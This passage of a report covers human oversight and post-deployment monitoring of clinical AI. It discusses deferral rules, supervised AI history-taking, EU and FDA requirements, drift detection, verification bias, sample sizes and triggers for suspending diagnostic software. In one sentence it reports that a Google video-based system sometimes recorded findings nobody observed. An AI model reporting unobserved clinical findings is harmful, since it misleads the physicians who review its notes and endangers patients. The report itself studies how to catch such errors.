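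The drawbacks are false alerts, which a second AI reading of radiology reports also produced, and the time someone must spend settling each disagreement. Clinicians may also take less care if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The software cannot fully make up for this because it lacks the findings that only the clinician could have collected.

### Passing some cases to a clinician

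Under *deferral*, a rule determines whether the system answers a case or passes it to a clinician. Google researchers published one such method, CoDoC, in 2023.

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's own decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. For each range of scores, compare how often the AI and the clinicians were right.
3. When a new case arrives, use the AI's answer if its score falls in a range where the AI did better. Otherwise, pass the case to a clinician.

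CoDoC needs no access to the image or the AI model's internals. On past data from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. Because these results were calculated from past cases, they do not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

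Agarwal's experiment also supports dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lung, depending on the AI's score and how serious it was to miss a case. When a miss was minor, the AI alone handled nearly everything. When a miss was very serious, radiologists took 51% of the cases, and for most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the prediction with their own information correctly, the best policy would have shown it to them much more often, so training them might change how cases should be divided.

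A rule based only on the AI's score does little to help the breathless woman. The software gives her a low score, and it is usually right about patients with low scores. The rule can send all of these patients to a doctor or none of them, but it can't identify those with swollen legs. The hospital also needs a rule based on the missing evidence. For example, the software could withhold a reassuring result until someone has examined the patient's legs and the natriuretic peptide result has arrived.

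When the system defers some cases to clinicians, nobody reviews the cases it handles itself. The hospital should have clinicians read a random sample of these without seeing the system's answers. The deferred cases can also get only nominal review if the clinician sees a provisional answer from the AI and simply confirms it.

### Showing what the system did not receive

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias could be reduced by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Probabilities are worth showing, but the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw them and still made mistakes, and a probability doesn't indicate whether an input is missing.

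A more direct prompt would list the missing inputs. Below the result, the screen could show that the software used only today's tracing and did not have the examination, the blood result or any earlier scan. None of the trials above tested this kind of prompt, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

Busy staff would soon stop noticing a full list under every result. The hospital can use the earlier calculation to list only findings that would raise an unflagged patient's risk above the 5% threshold. It can also ask staff for a finding instead of an acknowledgement. They can answer "Are both legs swollen?" with "yes", "no" or "not examined" in a few seconds, and the answer can trigger a scan.

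Staff can still click "no" without examining the patient's legs. In the hypothetical group, about 11% of unflagged patients have swollen legs. If the department's records show swelling in only 2% of its unflagged patients, the doctors are probably not checking for it.

### Supervising a conversation

A conversational system needs a different arrangement because it collects the evidence itself. In the Boston study of AMIE, a physician watched every conversation live, which is safe but takes at least as much of a doctor's time as holding the conversation would. In 2025 Google tested a less time-consuming arrangement with a version called g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then drafts a note, a diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care physician reviews and edits before the patient receives anything.

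The test used 60 simulated text consultations with actors as patients. A comparison group of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians took histories under the same ban on giving advice and also sent their drafts to supervising physicians. Raters judged g-AMIE's histories and drafts better, and the final decisions after supervision were also better. Supervision took less time than a full consultation had in earlier work. The comparison favoured g-AMIE because the clinicians were not used to taking a history without giving advice.

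The supervising physician in this arrangement works from a transcript and a draft, without having met the patient. She cannot tell from the note which questions g-AMIE never asked. If the system reports a finding that nobody observed, as Google's video system sometimes did, she will catch it only by checking the transcript. Some of the time saved by supervision could therefore come from physicians skipping that check.

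Some safeguards would help the reviewer check the AI's draft properly instead of just signing it. The draft could link every finding to the line of the conversation that supports it and list the warning signs that nobody asked about. The reviewer also needs the authority to contact the patient or arrange an examination before approving the plan. These safeguards take time, so patients wait longer for an answer.

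### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is usual for diagnostic products.

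These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. That date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still miss the woman's heart failure on review. The cardiologist with the tracing may understand the software's limits, know about automation bias and have full power to overrule the software, but the Article does not require her to have evidence that the software lacked.

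In the United States, independent review helps to determine whether software is a medical device in the first place. The FDA explained its current reading of the law in January 2026, in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. A program falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as a continuous series of readings.
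- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a written test report.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

The ECG software fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a cardiologist carefully checks its output. The same is true of software that reads X-rays. A language model that receives the typed words "ECG normal" could meet all four conditions, although it cannot check the tracing and the doctor using it may not be able to either. Urgency also matters, because the FDA does not expect a professional who must act immediately to be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

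In at least one respect, the 2026 version is more permissive than the one it replaced. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the program meets the other conditions. This may spare doctors a list of poor alternatives, but it also gives them a single answer to accept or reject, the format in which the radiologists in Dratsch's study made errors.

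To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that software include a plain-language description of its inputs and logic and alert the professional to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Such an alert would cover a blood result that failed to arrive, but it might not cover the state of the woman's legs, because the ECG software was never designed to receive that information.

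## Monitoring the system in use and deciding when to stop it

The ECG software can pass every trial and still become less accurate later if the hospital replaces its ECG machines, starts seeing older patients or diagnoses heart failure differently. *Drift* is a change in patients, equipment, practice or data after deployment that alters a system's performance. Baydili and colleagues also include changes in disease coding and in the other computer systems that supply the data.

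Nobody knows how many medical products drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found declining performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that the figure covers several fields and is not an estimate for pathology tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. With few patients in each period, chance alone could produce a swing of that size.

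A hospital can monitor the software's inputs for missing, late or altered data, and its outputs for changes in how often the software flags or defers and how often clinicians overrule it. It can also monitor patient outcomes for missed and false diagnoses. Staff can check inputs and outputs the same day, but they need outcomes to tell whether the software was right.

### Watching the inputs

The simplest check is to count the tracings that arrive blank or incomplete, or don't arrive at all. Suppose the software receives 200 tracings a day and about four (2%) are normally blank or incomplete. Chance alone would push the count to ten or more on about three days a year, so a count of ten is a good reason to call the engineers. The hospital should also track delays and basic properties of the tracings, such as average voltage, because a new machine may send tracings that are complete but look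 different. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs every input, output, time, model version and clinician response for this kind of monitoring.

Monitoring a system's inputs cannot detect changes in information the system never receives. Suppose a nearby cancer centre closes its follow-up clinic, and more breathless patients who had chemotherapy years ago start coming to the emergency department. The software misses more of these patients, but the input log shows nothing unusual because their tracings arrive complete and on time and look much like everyone else's.

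To find such a problem, clinicians have to repeat the silent trial's full-chart review on a random sample of patients, including those the system did not flag. The chart may not mention the chemotherapy either, so the reviewers should also call some of the patients.

### Watching the outputs

In the invented group of 1,000 breathless patients, the software flags 17%. A week with 300 patients should produce about 51 flags, and fewer than 32 or more than 70 would be unusual. A sudden fall might mean that an update changed the threshold, or only that fewer sick patients came. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the software still works, because the software could keep flagging 17% of patients but pick the wrong ones.

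Override rates are hard to interpret because a fall may only mean that clinicians have stopped checking carefully. Besides agreement or disagreement, clinicians using PACS-AI can record the correct label, the reason for their doubt, a note on image quality and what they did next. These details help the hospital tell a faulty image from a faulty reading.

Other software can check individual outputs. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) tested a group of models that monitors commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain by reading the same scans. The group's agreement with the product indicates how much to trust each answer. The method sorted the product's answers on 2,919 studies by confidence, without access to the product's internal workings. A hospital could also have a language model read each radiologist's report and record whether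 the report mentions a bleed. But the monitoring models have only the scan, so they can all agree on a wrong answer if the decisive evidence is in the patient's history.

### Diagnoses that arrive late or for only some patients

Late diagnoses can make recent performance look better than it is. Suppose the software flags 80 of 100 patients with heart failure, and doctors diagnose all 80 within a month. Only 5 of the 20 missed patients come back and are diagnosed in that time. The sensitivity then appears to be 80 of 85, or 94%, when it is actually 80%. The hospital should follow every patient for the same period, say 90 days, before including them in the count, although it will then learn of any decline at least three months late.

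Waiting does not help if some patients never have the test. In the EAGLE trial, about 50% of flagged patients and 17% of unflagged patients had a heart ultrasound. At those rates, ultrasounds would find 40 of the 80 flagged cases and on average 3.4 of the 20 unflagged ones, so the system's sensitivity would appear to be 92% when it is actually 80%. Statisticians call this error *verification bias*.

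Analysts can correct the estimate by weighting the cases. Each case found among flagged patients counts as two, because half of those patients had scans, and each case found among unflagged patients counts as about six. This brings the estimate back to 80%, but only if doctors choose whom to scan at random within each group. They are more likely to scan an unflagged patient who has swollen legs than one who doesn't. Offering a scan to a random sample of unflagged patients each month largely avoids the problem.

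### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Some systems predict an event that treatment can prevent. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. If the antibiotics prevent septic shock, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

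Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would go into shock. Clinicians treat 80 of the flagged patients, chosen at random, and treatment prevents half of the shocks among them.

| Patients counted | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had been treated | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 58 (69%) |
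| Everyone, with treatment | 24 of 100 (24%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Untreated patients only | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |

Counting both treated and untreated patients makes a system that works well look worse than it is. Counting only untreated patients gives the right positive predictive value but a sensitivity of 31%, because most high-risk patients were treated and so are not counted. Feng and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients at the same level of predicted risk and check whether the share who have the event has changed.

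That works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This condition fails when clinicians act on evidence the system lacks, as the emergency doctors in the gut-bleeding study seem to have done. If clinicians treat the flagged patients who look sickest, perhaps only 4 of the 20 left untreated would go into shock, which is 20% instead of 40%.

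The other condition is that this 20-point gap stays the same over time. A fall in the true rate from 40% to 30% would then appear as a fall from 20% to 10%, which the monitor would still detect. But clinicians may change which patients they treat as they come to trust the system, and that could look like a change in the model.

Feng and colleagues tested their monitoring method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm for the version they left unchanged, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay detection of a decline in its performance. If clinicians treat almost every high-risk patient, few untreated patients remain to show whether the predictions are still accurate.

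The hospital also has to choose what would count as a failure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, set out three options for a model that predicts readmission:

- The average positive and negative predictive values stay above set limits. Managers can understand this easily, but a decline in one group may leave the average unchanged.
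- The predictive values stay above set limits in every named subgroup. This needs more data, and testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely unless analysts allow for it.
- No group of patients, named or not, gets risk estimates that are too extreme. This is the most sensitive option, but an alarm may concern very few patients or a fault that was there from the start.

Assigning patients to treatment at random removes the influence of clinicians' choices from the data. This may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment after discharge, but not for antibiotics in suspected sepsis.

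### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a system had a sensitivity of 90% at launch, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 80%. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to sample about 4,300 patients at random and establish each patient's diagnosis.

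| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 15,800 | 3,160 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 4,300 | 860 |
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 1,200 | 240 |

At 2% prevalence, a department with 500 eligible patients a month would need almost nine months to detect the fall in sensitivity to 80%, even if it checked every patient. By then, the system would have missed about nine more patients than at its old sensitivity.

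The formula also assumes that the hospital tests only once. If it tests a new batch of patients every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for repeated checking, and Feng and colleagues' 2022 method is an elaborate version. In a simple version for the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each missed case adds 0.69 to a running total and each detected case subtracts 0.12, but the total never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity, there are nine detections for every miss, enough to cancel the increase. At 80% there are only four, so the total climbs until it crosses a limit, which analysts set by simulation to keep false alarms rare.

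### Reviewing disagreements first

Reviewers can find errors faster by starting with cases where the software and the clinician disagreed. This requires clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the software's output. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the software's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so it misses 40 of them.

| Software | Clinician | Patients | Patients with the disease |
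|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Suspects disease | 200 | 130 |
| Flag | Does not suspect it | 300 | 30 |
| No flag | Suspects disease | 300 | 24 |
| No flag | Does not suspect it | 9,200 | 16 |

The software missed 40 of the 9,500 patients it did not flag, or about one in 238. Among the 300 whom only the clinician suspected, it missed 24, or about one in 12. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied such disagreements between clinicians and fracture-detection software during the software's launch, and used the lessons in a checklist for later AI projects.

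Reviewing disagreements between the software and the clinician is a good way to find errors, but it gives a biased estimate of sensitivity. Among the 600 disagreements, the software caught 30 of 54 cases, or 56%. If the hospital instead assumes that the software and the clinician are right whenever they agree, it will count 230 of 254 cases as caught, or 91%, and conclude that nothing has changed.

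The 16 patients whom both the clinicians and the language model missed are *double faults*. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats a rise in double faults as a warning that the two are starting to make the same mistakes. It also recommends reviewing cases with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or an unusual illness, instead of a fixed share of cases. That makes sense for finding errors, but a hospital can't measure its double-fault rate unless it also samples cases without those signs.

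One compromise is to review all 800 patients in the first three rows and a random tenth of the 9,200 in the last, counting each missed case found in that tenth as ten. Reviewers would find one or two such cases on average. The estimated sensitivity would be 82% if they found one, 78% if they found two, and 87% if they found none. This estimate is uncertain, but less so than one from a simple random sample of 1,720 charts, the same number reviewed here, which would contain only about 34 cases.

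### How hospitals monitor now

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry to which radiology departments can send their results. The ACR says the registry collects the AI's output together with patient demographics, details of the scan and information from the radiologist's report. Departments can compare their software's stability and its agreement with those reports against national benchmarks, according to Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry*. Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* reports that an online portal helps departments detect drift. In 2026 the ACR also approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which covers implementation, monitoring and governance, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

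A registry can show that one hospital's results differ from those of other hospitals, which no hospital could learn alone. But the AI can agree with a radiologist's report and still be wrong, because radiologists miss abnormalities too. If radiologists see the AI's answer before writing their reports, they may also follow it, so agreement could rise while both become less accurate. A department should have some of its cases compared with later scans, biopsies or final diagnoses.

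Many hospitals do less than this. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022 but did little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift.

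Clinicians may have little part in whatever monitoring there is. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the review does not establish this, because some hospitals may have had unreported arrangements and 12 published studies are not a representative sample of hospitals. The result is still worrying, because engineers can see a broken data feed but usually cannot judge whether a patient's swollen legs should have changed the decision.

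### Incident reports and recalls

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer. These reports can expose faults that staff notice, such as software that attaches results to the wrong patient.

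A missed diagnosis is much less likely to produce a report. Suppose the breathless woman goes home without a scan and another hospital diagnoses her heart failure a month later. The doctors there may not know that software read her tracing. The first hospital may never hear of the diagnosis, and if it does, the emergency doctor may regard the miss as his own mistake. The software also didn't malfunction in the ordinary sense, since everyone expected it to miss 20 patients in 100. A lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe.

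Recalls have a similar limitation, because a device that has never been recalled may still have made errors that nobody noticed. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which supports closer monitoring in the first year. Not every recall takes a product off the market, since a manufacturer can often correct software with an update.

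A hospital can look for cases the software missed by starting from later diagnoses. Every month, staff can list patients newly diagnosed with heart failure, find those whose ECG the software read in the previous 90 days, and check its output. A review group can then examine the misses. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version of the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. The group would include clinical, informatics, patient-safety and operational staff, and would be independent of the developers and vendor. For each case, it would write a short summary, classify the failure, choose a corrective action, name the person responsible and plan a follow-up.

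### What regulators require after sale

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the ECG software might allow retraining on tracings from new machines. The hospital should ask for notice before each update, because the FDA's approval of a plan doesn't show that the new version works on the hospital's own patients.

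A change control plan also does not measure how an unchanged product performs in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the FDA lacked the capability to measure this. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned to let health systems share monitoring results using common measures. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on measuring real-world performance. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, open for comment until 19 October, also covers monitoring after sale. Neither the 2025 request for comment nor the discussion paper requires monitoring.

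Some companies want monitoring to replace part of the FDA's review. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* describes a petition that would shift certain radiology products from repeated review before updates towards continuing oversight. Rad AI sells radiology software, so it has an interest in the outcome. The change would be safer if hospitals could already detect a bad update quickly, but the sample sizes above suggest that most cannot.

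The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life and to report serious incidents to national authorities. The AI Act will add duties for hospitals. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires them to monitor a high-risk system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities immediately about a serious incident. For medical devices, these duties are due to start in August 2028, as is Article 14, and it is equally uncertain whether they will apply. Six months of logs would not be enough for a hospital that needs nine months to collect enough cases and another three to follow up the last patients.

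### When to restrict, retrain or withdraw the system

The hospital should write down its triggers for action before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the product. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping, and temporary suspension when patients' safety is at risk. The hospital should not wait for statistical proof before taking any action, since the software could go on missing patients for months. Stopping can also harm patients if the software still finds some whom doctors would overlook. Restricting its use is often a sensible first step because the hospital can easily reverse it.

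*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate on average while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients, so the triggers have to cover each of these separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* also proposes counting near misses and giving patients and frontline staff an easy way to report problems.

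Retraining should wait until somebody knows the cause. If a new machine distorts the tracings, repairing the machine may be enough. Retraining can also introduce a new error when the system has already changed care. If treatment prevented shock in most flagged patients, the retrained model could learn to rate such patients as low risk, just as the pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as protective.

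Someone also has to decide whether a retrained version is good enough to use. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a framework from Sweden's Karolinska Institutet that uses rules written in advance to approve each new version, approve it conditionally, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so staff who reject an update can still learn that the current version needs attention.

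The hospital might set the following triggers for the ECG software. The numbers are examples, and the 70% is the pass mark from the silent trial.

| What the hospital finds | Action | Condition for resuming normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more blank or incomplete tracings in a day | Restrict: hide results from the affected machines | Engineers repair the feed and test it |
| A new type of ECG machine or a new software version | Restrict: hide its results, or keep the old version | A short silent trial meets the pass rule |
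| More missed cases in one group, such as patients who have had chemotherapy | Restrict: do not use the software for that group | Full-chart review shows adequate sensitivity in the group |
| Predicted risks that no longer match observed rates | Retrain or recalibrate, once the cause is clear | The new version performs well on later patients |
| Estimated sensitivity below 70% after 90 days' follow-up, including a sample of unflagged patients | Suspend, then retrain if the fault is in the model | A new silent trial meets the pass rule |
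| A death or serious injury to which the software may have contributed | Suspend the same day, save the logs and make any required report | The review group finds the cause and confirms the remedy |
| No remedy by the agreed deadline, or no remaining benefit over ordinary care | Withdraw | The hospital assesses the product again from the beginning |
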